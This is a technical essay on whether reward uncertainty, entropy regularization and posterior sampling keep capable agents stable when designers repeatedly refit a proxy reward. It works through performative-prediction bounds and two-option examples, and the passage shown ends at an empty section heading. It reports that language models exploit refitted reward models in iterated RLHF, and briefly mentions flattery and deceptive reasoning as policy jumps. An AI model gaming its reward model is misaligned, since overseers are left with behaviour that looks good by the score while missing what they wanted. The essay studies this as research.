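# Reward uncertainty and robust optimization as sources of smooth behavior in capable agents

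## The refitting loop and why a sharp optimizer can break it

In reinforcement learning and decision theory, an agent is a system that chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a numerical score for what happens. Designers can seldom write down a score for what they want, so they give the agent a *proxy reward*, something measurable (a rating, a click, a travel time) that usually goes along with the real goal. Proxies track the goal less well as the agent optimizes them. Goodhart's law, the economists' maxim that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it, describes the usual way this happens. The usual repair is to collect new data and refit the proxy.

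Two ideas about agent design bear on that repair. Under *reward uncertainty*, the agent treats the proxy as evidence and assigns probabilities to the rewards the designer might have meant. Under *robust optimization*, the agent picks the policy (its rule for choosing actions, possibly at random) with the best worst-case performance across a set of rewards. The usual argument for both is that they encourage caution, since an agent that doubts its reward has less reason to do something drastic for it. A second argument is that either kind of agent might behave smoothly, responding to a small change in the proxy with a small change in behavior, even if it is a very strong optimizer. A designer who keeps refitting the proxy has good reason to want this, because the data for each refit come from the agent's own behavior.

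### Posting, responding, refitting

In each round of the loop, the designer posts a proxy, the agent responds to it, and the agent's behavior produces data. The designer then refits the proxy to those data and posts the result, which starts the next round.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models, is a clear example. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to score well on it. After enough training, the language model writes answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, and the scores for those answers become unreliable. Developers then collect new comparisons of the latest model's answers, fit a new reward model, and train the language model again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation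 in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this with a small language model of 410 million parameters. They used a much larger reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the "true" score. The refitted reward models grew more robust from round to round, but for most methods the gains shrank after three rounds, and the language model still exploited the reward model a little after all four rounds under every design they tried. Four rounds are too few to show whether the loop had settled or was still drifting.

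Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) founded the general theory in *Performative Prediction*, which studies predictions that change what they predict. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation service that recommends a side road as the fastest way home after a concert. Enough drivers take the road that it is no longer the fastest. They regard the phenomenon as wider than Goodhart's law because it can happen, as in this example, without anyone gaming the prediction. In most of this literature, a population of people reacts to the prediction. The same mathematics applies here, where a single agent reacts by optimizing whatever proxy the designer has posted.

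The basic theory assumes that the response depends only on the latest proxy. Iterated RLHF fits this assumption if the developer restarts from the same base model each round, but less well if the developer continues training from the previous round's policy.

### When refitting settles

Write θ for the parameters of the posted proxy and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once the agent has responded to it. The designer refits by minimizing an average loss ℓ on those data:

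θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A *stable point* is a proxy that refitting leaves unchanged, so that θ = G(θ). It is the best fit to the data it produces, but it need not be the best proxy the designer could have posted. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under suitable regularity conditions, stable points lie close to the best proxy.

Whether the loop reaches a stable point depends on how strongly the data react and on the shape of the loss. The *sensitivity* ε measures the reaction. It is the smallest number for which

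W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of proxies, where W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. In other words ε is a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, and a map with a finite one cannot jump. The loss enters through two further constants. It is β-smooth if its gradient in θ changes at most β times as fast as the data or the parameters do. It is γ-strongly convex if it curves upward everywhere at least as steeply as the parabola γθ²/2, which gives every fitting problem a single, well-marked minimum.

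Perdomo and colleagues proved that under these assumptions

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖.

If ε < γ/β, each refit therefore brings any two proxies closer together. There is exactly one stable point, and after t rounds the distance to it is at most (εβ/γ)ᵗ times the initial distance. This bound shrinks about a thousandfold in ten rounds when εβ/γ is 0.5, but takes 66 rounds to shrink as much when εβ/γ is 0.9.

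Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives a short proof. It starts with two proxies, θ and φ, and refits on the data from each to get G(θ) and G(φ). The average gradient on φ's data is zero at G(φ), because G(φ) minimizes the loss there. On θ's data, the average gradient at G(φ) has size at most εβ‖θ − φ‖, because the two distributions are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart and the gradient changes at most β times as fast as the data. The loss on θ's data is minimized at G(θ), so by strong convexity the gradient at G(φ) also has size at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖. Hence γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖, and dividing by γ gives the result.

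The bound is tight. Suppose the loss is the squared error (z − θ)², for which β = γ, so the condition is ε < 1. Suppose also that the agent's response puts all the data at the single value 1 + εθ. Each refit sets the proxy to that value, so the distance between two proxies is multiplied by exactly ε per round. At ε = 1, every refit adds 1 to the proxy and no stable point exists. When ε > 1, a stable point exists at 1/(1 − ε), but refitting moves the proxy away from it. The guarantee also requires strong convexity. Perdomo and colleagues give a linear loss for which refitting alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is.

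A designer can do somewhat better than plain refitting. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that no sharper analysis can improve the rate (εβ/γ)ᵗ for plain refitting. It also shows that, in a related setting with a different measure of sensitivity, fitting on the average of the last two rounds' data moves the threshold from 1 to about 1.155. Wolf and colleagues likewise found that pooling the preference data from all rounds worked far better than other ways of handling the data, though a pooled dataset is also larger. The general problem becomes hard soon after the threshold. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding a stable point is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a margin proportional to the error one will tolerate.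 That makes it as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, a task for which nobody expects a fast algorithm. The result holds even for squared loss and responses that are linear in θ. The known way around it is to let the designer randomize over several proxies, which *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows can be stable with no bound on ε.

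A designer who posts one proxy at a time should therefore aim for ε < γ/β. This condition guarantees that the loop settles even in the worst case, though some loops settle without it. The designer controls β and γ by choosing the loss, and the agent's response determines ε.

### Values move smoothly and actions do not

Suppose an agent always takes the option with the highest reward, and the proxy gives 0.51 to one option and 0.49 to another. If a refit swaps the two numbers, the agent switches options, even though the most it can earn is still 0.51. In general, a refit never changes the maximum reward by more than the largest change to any single option's reward, but an arbitrarily small change can alter which option has the highest reward.

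In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) works this out for agents that act over many steps, with language models in mind. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and leads to a new state, and the agent discounts reward by a factor η below 1 for each step of delay. Let Q(s, a) be the best total discounted reward available after taking action a in state s. If the reward function changes by at most δ everywhere, Q changes by at most δ from the immediate reward, plus η times its own largest change from later rewards. Writing Δ for the largest change in Q, this gives Δ ≤ δ + ηΔ, so Δ ≤ δ/(1 − η). Optimal values therefore have Lipschitz constant 1/(1 − η) with respect to the reward function, which is finite but large when η is close to 1 (100 for η = 0.99).

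The policy has no similar guarantee. Xu shows that the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward if the best action is unique in every state and stays unique for all nearby rewards. Where two actions tie, the policy jumps. To prove this, Xu raises the Q-value of one tied action by a tiny amount δ and finds a reward function that produces the altered values. The new reward function differs from the old by at most (1 + η)δ, and under it the favored action is the only optimal one, so an agent that had been taking the other action must switch. Choosing randomly between tied actions does not remove the jump. If m actions tie and the agent picks among them uniformly, the same change in reward moves a share (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is at least half.

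Xu argues that exact ties are common in language, where many continuations of a text are equally good and a reward that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish between them. Xu also interprets a range of reported failures in language models, including sudden flattery and deceptive reasoning, as jumps of this kind. That interpretation is less rigorous than the theorems, which concern exactly optimal policies, because real training runs stop short of optimality. The refitting loop gives another reason to take ties seriously. When a refit lowers the proxy's reward for whatever the agent has just overused, it pushes the proxy toward a tie.

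A version of this problem arises in strategic classification, the study of people who adapt to a known decision rule. Loan applicants who know the cutoff exactly and care only about passing it will either move just up to it or not move at all. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proves that such a population produces a discontinuous distribution of features unless nobody reacts. A stable cutoff still exists if every applicant behaves this way, but in the paper's one-dimensional model it disappears when any fraction of the population never reacts, and a lender who keeps refitting swings between two cutoffs. (The loss in this model counts errors, so the theorem above does not apply directly.) Jagadeesan et al. also doubt that real applicants are so exact. Lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 in 2003, but the distribution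 of credit scores from that year shows no break there. People respond with noise, and adding noise to the model restores smoothness and a stable cutoff.

The standard way to add noise to an artificial agent is entropy regularization, a bonus for keeping the policy random. The optimal policy is then a softmax, where the probability of each action is proportional to exp(kQ). The *inverse temperature* k sets how sharply the choice responds to differences in value. At k = 0 the agent ignores the reward, and as k goes to infinity it becomes an exact maximizer. Xu proves that this policy is Lipschitz in the reward, with constant k/(2(1 − η)) if we measure the change in policy by the share of probability that moves. Xu also notes that the agent gives up some reward for this smoothness.

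The constant is finite for every finite k, but it can be large. With k = 10 and a discount factor of 0.99 it is 500, so the bound permits a complete change of behavior when the reward moves by 0.002. A finite constant rules out jumps, but convergence also requires the sensitivity to be below a specific threshold.

### Two options

A small example makes all this concrete and serves for the rest of the argument. An agent repeatedly chooses between options A and B, say two roads for a fleet of vans. Let θ be A's share of the choices in the last round. The designer, who wants to avoid crowding, posts a proxy that favors A by

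x = 1/2 − θ.

The *option gap* x is positive if A had less than half the traffic and negative if it had more. The agent picks A with probability p(x). Over a large number of choices A's next share is then

θₜ₊₁ = p(1/2 − θₜ).

This is an instance of the refitting loop with squared loss. If each choice is recorded as z = 1 for A and z = 0 for B, the θ that minimizes the average of (z − θ)² is the mean of z, which is A's share. For squared loss, γ/β = 1. The earth mover's distance between two rounds of such data is the difference in A's share, so the sensitivity ε equals the steepest slope of p. The convergence condition is therefore that the slope of p stays below 1, which one can check on a graph of p.

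An exact maximizer picks A whenever x is above zero and B whenever it is below, so p jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. If no vans start on road A, the gap is 1/2, so every van takes A and the share becomes 1. The gap is then −1/2, so every van takes B and the share returns to 0. The share alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues use an almost identical example to show that stable points need not exist. If the agent tosses a fair coin at an exact tie, θ = 1/2 becomes a stable point, but a useless one, because a single surplus van in the data restarts the full alternation.

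A softmax agent has p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−kx)). Its slope, k·p(1 − p), reaches a maximum of k/4 at the tie, where p = 1/2, so the condition holds if k is below 4. This agrees with Xu's constant, which is k/2 in a single-step choice (where η is zero), because changing each option's reward by δ in opposite directions moves the gap by 2δ. The table follows the loop from θ = 0.

| Agent | Steepest slope of p | A's share, round by round | Long run |
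|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, k = 2 | 0.5 | 0, 0.73, 0.39, 0.56, 0.47, 0.51 | settles at 0.5 |
| Softmax, k = 5 | 1.25 | 0, 0.92, 0.11, 0.88, 0.13, 0.86 | alternates between about 0.15 and 0.85 |
| Softmax, k = 8 | 2 | 0, 0.98, 0.02, 0.98, 0.02, 0.98 | alternates between about 0.02 and 0.98 |
| Exact maximizer | unbounded | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | alternates between 0 and 1 |

At k = 4, the loop still approaches 1/2, but more and more slowly. Above 4, the share 1/2 remains a stable point, but the loop moves away from it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the reason such a point exists to 1954 work on public forecasts by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and by Herbert Simon. A continuous curve drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to cross the diagonal somewhere, so a continuous response always has at least one proxy that its own consequences confirm. Continuity guarantees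 that this point exists, and a slope below 1 guarantees that the loop converges to it. The exact maximizer has neither guarantee because its response jumps.

The example depends on two design choices. The first is the scale of the proxy, which sets the threshold of 4. If the designer posted a gap of 2(1/2 − θ), the loop would fail above k = 2. The second is that the refit counteracts the agent's last move. If the sign were reversed, so that the proxy favored whichever road was already popular, an exact maximizer would stay on one road, which is stable though not necessarily good. A jump in behavior does damage when the refit counteracts it, as happens whenever a designer corrects for overuse or exploitation of the proxy.

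Softmax cannot keep an agent smooth if the agent also optimizes well. At k = 4, with the gap at its widest, the agent still takes the road it rates as worse about 12 percent of the time, and anything that makes it choose more reliably raises k and steepens p. Regularization in practice can also be very light. Wolf and colleagues penalized departures from the starting model with a weight of 0.0001. The policy that exactly optimizes such an objective reweights the starting model by a softmax factor with k = 10,000, though their training may not have come near that optimum. Reward scales differ between settings, so this k cannot be compared directly with the threshold of 4, but temperature is unlikely to keep an agent smooth at so high a k.

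Reward uncertainty could make an agent's behavior smooth without adding randomness to its choices. An agent that is unsure what the designer wants could optimize perfectly and still respond gradually, because a small shift in the proxy is only a small piece of evidence about the true reward. The claim to test is that this uncertainty flattens p and keeps its slope below 1 without making the agent less capable.

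## Maximizing expected reward under a posterior

When its proxy is refit, an uncertain agent first updates its beliefs about the true reward, then changes its behavior based on those beliefs. If both steps are Lipschitz, so is the whole response, and its constant is at most the product of theirs. If either step jumps, the response can jump too. The most familiar agent of this kind is an *expected-reward maximizer*. It holds a *posterior over rewards*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible true rewards given the evidence so far, and picks the option with the highest average reward under that posterior.

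### From the proxy to beliefs

In the two-road example, let g be the true option gap, the amount by which the designer really prefers road A to road B. Suppose the agent's prior for g is a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². The agent treats the posted gap x as a noisy reading of g, with a normal error of variance σ². Bayes' rule then gives a normal posterior with variance wσ² and mean

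m + w(x − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

If a refit moves x by δ, the posterior mean moves by wδ and the posterior variance stays the same. Since w is below 1, the agent's estimate always moves less than the proxy did. It moves half as far if the prior variance equals the noise variance (τ = σ), and a tenth as far if the noise variance is nine times the prior variance.

A designer chooses a proxy for the behavior it will produce, which this calculation ignores by treating the proxy like an instrument reading. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds its likelihood on how designers choose proxies. In its leading example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass, without thinking of the lava that the robot later encounters. The training map has no lava, so a reward that forbids lava and a reward that ignores it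 would have produced the same behavior there, and the engineer's proxy is no evidence for one over the other.

To state the likelihood, write r for the weights that the true reward puts on features of behavior, such as path length or time spent on grass. Write φ(θ) for the average features of the agent's behavior when it optimizes the proxy θ in the training environment. Then

P(θ | r) = exp(λ r·φ(θ)) / Z(r).

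Here r·φ(θ) is the true reward of the behavior that θ produces, λ measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies, and Z(r) is the sum of the numerator over every proxy the designer could have chosen. A proxy is therefore more likely the higher the true reward that results from optimizing it in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this inference is approximately the same as inferring an expert's reward from λ demonstrations with features φ(θ).

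The proxy enters this formula only through the behavior φ(θ). If the agent assumes an exact planner, φ(θ) and the posterior both jump where two plans tie and stay constant between ties. Suppose that the true gap is 1 or −1 with equal prior probability, that the designer could as easily have posted a negative gap as a positive one, and that λ = 2. An exact planner chooses A for any positive posted gap x, so the agent's probability that A is truly better is 0.88 whether x is 0.001 or 0.5. For any negative x, that probability is 0.12.

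Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the jump by assuming that the designer expects a softmax planner. With inverse temperature k, the steepest slope of the posterior mean in the example is λk/4, or k/2 when λ = 2. The agent's beliefs are smooth because it assumes that its designer expected some randomness. If the designer expects a near-perfect optimizer, k is large and the beliefs change almost as abruptly as the behavior. A capable agent could keep its beliefs smooth by assuming that its designer expected a noisy planner, but its inferences would then rest on a false assumption about the designer.

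*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to several proxies, each written for its own environment, and treats all of them as evidence about one true reward. This is close to a sequence of refits, but the extension assumes that the designer writes each proxy from the true reward and the environment alone. Refitting violates this assumption because the designer fits each new proxy to behavior that the previous one produced.

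### When posteriors are stable

Statisticians have studied how beliefs depend on data in the more general setting of inverse problems, where one infers hidden causes from noisy measurements. Stuart's *Inverse problems* (2010) gave conditions under which the posterior is Lipschitz in the data. In *On the well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems* (2019), Latz regards those conditions as hard to verify in practice and requires only that the posterior be continuous in the data. Continuity alone cannot establish the convergence condition, because it provides no Lipschitz constant to compare with γ/β.

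In *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Sprungk (2019) gives an explicit bound on how far the posterior can move when the data change. Each likelihood is scaled so that its largest value is 1. Let q be the average of the original likelihood over the prior. If new data change the log-likelihood by δ on average over the prior, the share of posterior probability that moves is at most δ/q. Informative data make q small because they fit only a small part of the prior, and at q = 0.01 the bound is 100δ. More informative data can therefore make beliefs more sensitive to changes in the data, and Cvetković and Lie (2025) prove in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors* that in general they will.

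Sprungk's theorem bounds the change in beliefs by the change in the log-likelihood. In inverse reward design with an exact planner, the log-likelihood jumps where two plans tie for best, so the theorem does not rule out a jump in beliefs.

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2013) gives a different kind of counterexample to stability. In one case, a statistician estimates the mean of an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 from a single observation very close to 1/2. The model's distributions range from ones with nearly all their probability near 0 to ones with nearly all of it near 1. A parameter with a uniform prior determines the distribution, and the estimate of the mean is 1/2.

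A slightly altered model divides the density of every distribution by a billion in a narrow gap around 1/2, except for distributions in the top thousandth of the parameter range, which put nearly all their probability near 1. The alteration moves as little probability as one likes if the gap is narrow enough. But the observation falls inside the gap, where only the exempted distributions still have appreciable density, so the estimate moves close to 1. A mirror-image alteration moves it close to 0. Owhadi and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for almost any model of continuous data, however many observations there are, if the measurements are precise enough.

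This result does not imply that a refit will overturn an agent's beliefs. The counterexample changes the model and holds the data fixed, whereas a refit changes the data (the proxy) and leaves the agent's model alone. The danger is greater for a designer who tries to predict the agent's response from an approximate copy of its model. Sprungk points out that even then, much depends on how one measures the distance between models. In the counterexample, the two models' log-likelihoods at the observed point differ by about 21 (the natural logarithm of a billion) over 99.9 percent of the parameter range, so the models are far apart by Sprungk's measure and the reversal is consistent with his theorem.

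Owhadi and colleagues also report that Bayesian inference is robust when the data can take only finitely many values. Suppose a bag holds 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the rest are fair. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the biased one is 0.91, and a small error in the count of coins hardly changes that probability. A person's choice between two answers from a language model has only two possible values, so preference data are closer to the coin example than to the continuous case.

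Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. If every hypothesis gives the data the same probability, the posterior equals the prior, which is perfectly robust but reflects no learning. In one of their examples, the highest probability that any admissible prior gives to a certain event is 0.5. If the probability that each hypothesis gives the data can differ from a reference value by up to a factor of 2 in either direction, the highest posterior probability rises to 0.8, and with a factor of 10 it reaches 0.99. The normal update has a mild form of the same conflict, since w determines both how much the agent learns from the proxy and how far a change in the proxy moves its estimate.

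### From beliefs to a choice

Suppose now that the agent's beliefs do respond smoothly to the proxy. To see what an expected-reward maximizer does with them, take a fixed policy and let d(s, a) be its *occupancy measure*, which is how often, with discounting, the policy visits each pair of state s and action a. Under a reward function R, the policy earns the sum of d(s, a)R(s, a) over all such pairs. If the agent gives probability b(R) to each possible reward function, the policy's expected reward is

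Σ_R b(R) Σ_{s,a} d(s, a)R(s, a) = Σ_{s,a} d(s, a)R̄(s, a), where R̄(s, a) = Σ_R b(R)R(s, a).

Swapping the two sums proves the equality. The right-hand side is what the policy would earn if the mean reward R̄ were the true reward. Since the equality holds for every policy, the agent ranks policies exactly as it would if it were certain that the reward was R̄. Xu's result about ties therefore applies to R̄ unchanged, and the agent's behavior jumps wherever two actions tie under R̄.

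Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point in an appendix, remarking that maximizing the average would throw away the uncertainty they had worked to compute. Their robot instead plans for the worst of several rewards drawn from its posterior, which keeps it off the lava. The training map had no lava, so the agent's beliefs about the weight on lava still match its prior. If the prior for that weight is independent of the others and centered on zero, an expected-reward maximizer treats lava as neutral and drives across it whenever that is the shortest route.

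In the two-road example, the mean reward favors A when m + w(x − m) is positive, which happens when x is above −mσ²/τ². The response p is still a step from 0 to 1. If m = 0 the step is at x = 0, and it stays there however wide the posterior is. (An agent that drew a reward at random from the posterior and acted on it would behave differently, because the width would then matter.)

A prior that favors one road moves the step without smoothing it. Suppose m = 0.1 and the agent treats each round's proxy as its only evidence. If the noise variance is four times the prior variance, the step is at −0.4. The loop from θ = 0 then alternates as before, because the posted gaps of 1/2 and −1/2 lie on opposite sides of the step. If the noise variance is six times the prior variance, the step is at −0.6, and the loop settles only because the proxy no longer affects the agent's choice. The posted gap never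 falls that low, so every van takes road A in every round.

The equivalence with the mean reward R̄ assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward while it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that letting the agent question its designer will be key to the problem. The designer's answers depend on the true reward, so R̄ alone no longer determines the agent's best policy. But expected reward is still linear in the agent's initial beliefs for any fixed rule for asking and acting, so the agent still switches abruptly from one rule to another at beliefs where the two tie.

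Some AI alignment researchers also worry that averaging over utility functions only relocates the original problem. The designer now has to specify the right distribution over rewards instead of the right reward. If that distribution is wrong, a strong optimizer can exploit the error in the mean reward just as it would exploit an error in a single proxy. The objection also applies to some extent to the robust alternative. To make an agent guard against an adversary, the designer has to specify what the adversary can do, which may be no easier than specifying a prior.

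### Continuous choices

The linearity argument shows that the agent maximizes the mean reward, but such an agent need not jump between actions if its options form a continuum. Suppose the expected reward is strongly concave in the action, with constant h, and changing the proxy by δ changes the slope of the expected reward by at most Lδ. The slope at the old best action was zero, so after the change it is at most Lδ. Since the curvature is at least h, the slope returns to zero within a distance of Lδ/h, so the best action moves no farther than that.

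In the van example, doubt about the proxy can make the loop converge even though the agent optimizes perfectly. The agent sends a fraction a of the vans along road A, and an uneven split costs it h(a − 1/2)²/2, perhaps in driver overtime. With m = 0, the best fraction is 1/2 + (w/h)x, cut off at 0 and 1. If h = 0.8, an agent that takes the proxy at face value (w = 1) has a response slope of 1.25, and from θ = 0 it alternates between 0 and 1. An agent with w = 0.5 has a slope of 0.625, and its shares run 0, 0.81, 0.30, 0.62, 0.42, 0.55 and settle at 1/2. However, the designer could have achieved the same result by halving the posted gap, and without the cost of uneven splits both agents would jump between 0 and 1.

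### A cutoff the agent cannot see

Uncertainty has a larger effect when it changes the shape of the expected reward. The chance of passing a test jumps from 0 to 1 at a known pass mark, but it can rise gradually with the score if the pass mark is uncertain. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, study applicants in this position. Each applicant has a prior over the pass mark and can raise their score. They maximize their probability of passing minus the number of points they add.

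If the prior is uniform over an interval, the chance of passing has no jumps, but applicants' behavior in Cohen and colleagues' solution can still jump. Within the interval, each extra point raises the chance of passing by 1 divided by the interval's length. When the interval is shorter than 1, this gain exceeds what the applicant gives up for the point, so an applicant who moves at all goes to the top of the interval. Everyone who starts less than 1 below the top does so, and everyone farther away stays put. Applicants who know the cutoff follow the same rule, with the cutoff in place of the top, so the jump is equally large. When the interval is longer than 1, nobody moves.

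A prior over a few separate cutoffs can split the jump into smaller ones. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, applicants at 1.9 or above are qualified, and the actual cutoff is 2. If applicants know the cutoff, everyone above 1 climbs to 2, and the test classifies only 55 percent of people correctly. If they instead believe the cutoff is 1.8 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, those between 0.9 and 1.8 climb to 1.8 and fail. Climbing from 1.8 to 2 adds only 0.1 to the perceived chance of passing, which is worth the effort only for people who start above 1.9, so the test classifies essentially everyone correctly. The uncertainty helps the designer a great deal, but the applicants' response still has two jumps, of 0.9 and 0.1, instead of the single jump of 1 under full knowledge.

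The chosen score can still jump under a smoother prior. Suppose an applicant with a score of 0 believes that the cutoff is normally distributed around an estimate c, with standard deviation 0.2. Climbing a little farther is worthwhile only where the density of this distribution is above 1, which is the band within 0.235 of c. Below the band, each step costs more than it gains, so staying at 0 is a local optimum. The top of the band is another local optimum, where the chance of passing is 0.88. Reaching it costs c + 0.235, so the applicant climbs if c is below about 0.64. As c rises toward 0.64, the chosen score rises smoothly to 0.88, but once c passes 0.64, the chosen score drops to 0.

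| Standard deviation of the believed cutoff | Applicant gives up when c exceeds | Drop in the chosen score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (known cutoff) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 or more | never climbs | none |

Greater uncertainty shrinks the drop, but it removes the drop completely only when the applicant stops responding to the test.

The outcome changes if each further point takes more effort than the last. Suppose reaching a score y takes effort hy²/2, and let d be the standard deviation of the believed cutoff. Expected reward minus effort is strongly concave if h is greater than the steepest slope of the normal density, which is 0.242/d². There is then only one local optimum, so the applicant's chosen score cannot jump. If the cutoff is known, d is zero and no h is large enough, but if d = 0.5, any h above 0.97 is enough. Reward uncertainty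 then makes a perfect optimizer's behavior continuous, while it still responds to the test. The response can still be steep, since a small change in c can change the chosen score by about 30 times as much when h = 1, but by at most 0.94 times as much when h = 2.

*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar softening when applicants are unsure how much each feature counts toward their score. An applicant who knows the weights and has linear costs can put all effort into the feature that raises the score most per unit of cost, and a small change in the weights can move all of that effort to another feature. If the applicant instead has a normal prior over the weights, the best plan may spread effort over several features.

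To see why, suppose an applicant needs one more point and wants a 95 percent chance of getting it. Two features each yield one point per unit of effort on average, with independent standard deviations of 0.3. Relying on one feature takes 1.97 units of effort, but splitting the effort equally takes only 1.54, because errors in the two weights partly cancel. The smoothing comes from the applicant's goal as well as from the uncertainty. The applicants in Efthymiou and colleagues' model minimize effort subject to a required chance of passing, which penalizes variance. An applicant who needed only the expected score to reach the pass mark could still put all their effort into one feature.

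## Acting on a sampled reward, and populations with varied beliefs

*Posterior sampling* lets the width of the posterior affect behavior, which it cannot do in an expected-reward maximizer. The agent

1. updates its posterior over rewards, using the latest proxy as evidence,
2. draws one reward at random from that posterior, and
3. acts optimally for the drawn reward, as if it were certainly the true one.

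William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for clinical trials, and many authors call it Thompson sampling. A doctor with two treatments gives each new patient a treatment with a probability equal to the chance that it is the better one, given the results so far. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes its modern use in problems such as recommendation and route finding, where an agent must balance earning reward now against learning things useful later. The doctor's rule is useful for the refitting loop because the agent's chance of taking an option equals the posterior probability that the option is best, and this probability changes gradually if the agent's beliefs do.

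### Why behavior moves no further than beliefs

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the share of probability that one must move to turn one into the other. Suppose a refit changes the agent's posterior from P to P′, and the distance between them is 0.1. As Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018) explain in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, one can then draw a pair of rewards, one from P and one from P′, so that the two are identical 90 percent of the time. If the same planner is given both rewards, the resulting policies are identical whenever the rewards are. The policies therefore differ at most 10 percent of the time, which means the distribution over policies has moved by at most 0.1.

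In symbols, TV(f(X), f(Y)) ≤ TV(X, Y) for any function f. Here f is the planner. It doesn't have to be continuous, so the planner can be perfect, switch abruptly at every tie, and choose among millions of options. Each sampled policy is as sharp as an exact maximizer's, and a refit changes only the probability of drawing it.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves this as one case of a broader result. It calls an algorithm n-Monte Carlo if its distribution over actions moves at most n times as far as its posterior. Any rule that uses the posterior only by drawing n random samples from it qualifies, so posterior sampling, which draws one, has n = 1. Some Bayesian rules have no such bound. For example, an agent that takes a particular option whenever there is any chance that it is best will switch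 to it when that chance rises from zero to one in a billion.

The broader result also helps explain why the expected-reward maximizer jumps. An agent could draw n rewards, average them, and pick the option with the highest average. With n = 1, this is posterior sampling. As n grows, the average approaches the posterior mean, so the agent approaches an expected-reward maximizer, and the bound grows without limit.

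For normal posteriors the bound has a simple form. Let σ now stand for the standard deviation of the posterior (in the normal update of the previous section, σ² was the noise variance), and suppose a refit moves the posterior mean from μ to μ′ without changing σ. According to a formula that Devroye and colleagues quote, the total variation distance is the probability that a standard normal variable lands within ‖μ − μ′‖/(2σ) of zero. The standard normal density is never higher than 1/√(2π), so

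TV ≤ ‖μ − μ′‖ / (σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40 ‖μ − μ′‖ / σ.

*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) shows that for small shifts this is an equality to leading order, in any number of dimensions. The constant therefore doesn't depend on the number of options, but the distance can grow with it because it is Euclidean. For example, if a refit changes the estimated reward of each of 100 options by δ, the mean moves by 10δ.

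### The two roads again

In the van example, suppose the agent's posterior for the true gap is normal, with its mean at the posted gap x and standard deviation σ. The agent takes road A when the gap it draws is positive, so

p(x) = Φ(x/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The slope of p is steepest at the tie, where it equals 1/(σ√(2π)). The loop is therefore sure to settle if σ exceeds about 0.40. The table assumes that each round averages over a very large number of separate draws.

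| Posterior standard deviation σ | Steepest slope of p | A's share, round by round | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0, 0.73, 0.38, 0.56, 0.47, 0.51 | settles at 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 0, 0.95, 0.07, 0.93, 0.08, 0.92 | alternates between about 0.08 and 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 3.99 | 0, 1.00, 0.00, 1.00, 0.00, 1.00 | alternates between almost 0 and almost 1 |

These numbers are similar to those for softmax, and sampling also loses some reward. At σ = 0.40, where the gap is widest, the agent takes the road it rates as worse about 11 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for softmax at its own threshold. But the two agents randomize in different situations. If one option is slightly worse than another under every reward in the posterior, a posterior sampler never takes it, while a softmax agent takes it almost as often as the better one.

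A prior makes the response even less steep. If the prior is centered on zero and the prior and noise standard deviations are both 0.5, the posterior mean moves half as far as x and the posterior standard deviation is 0.35. The steepest slope is then 0.5 × 0.40/0.35, or about 0.56, so the loop settles even though σ is below 0.40.

Sampling does not make behavior smooth if the beliefs being sampled jump. In the earlier example of inverse reward design with an exact planner, the probability that A is truly better jumped between 0.12 and 0.88 at the tie. A posterior sampler chooses A with that same probability, so A's share of the traffic also jumps between 0.12 and 0.88.

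### The same bound in data privacy

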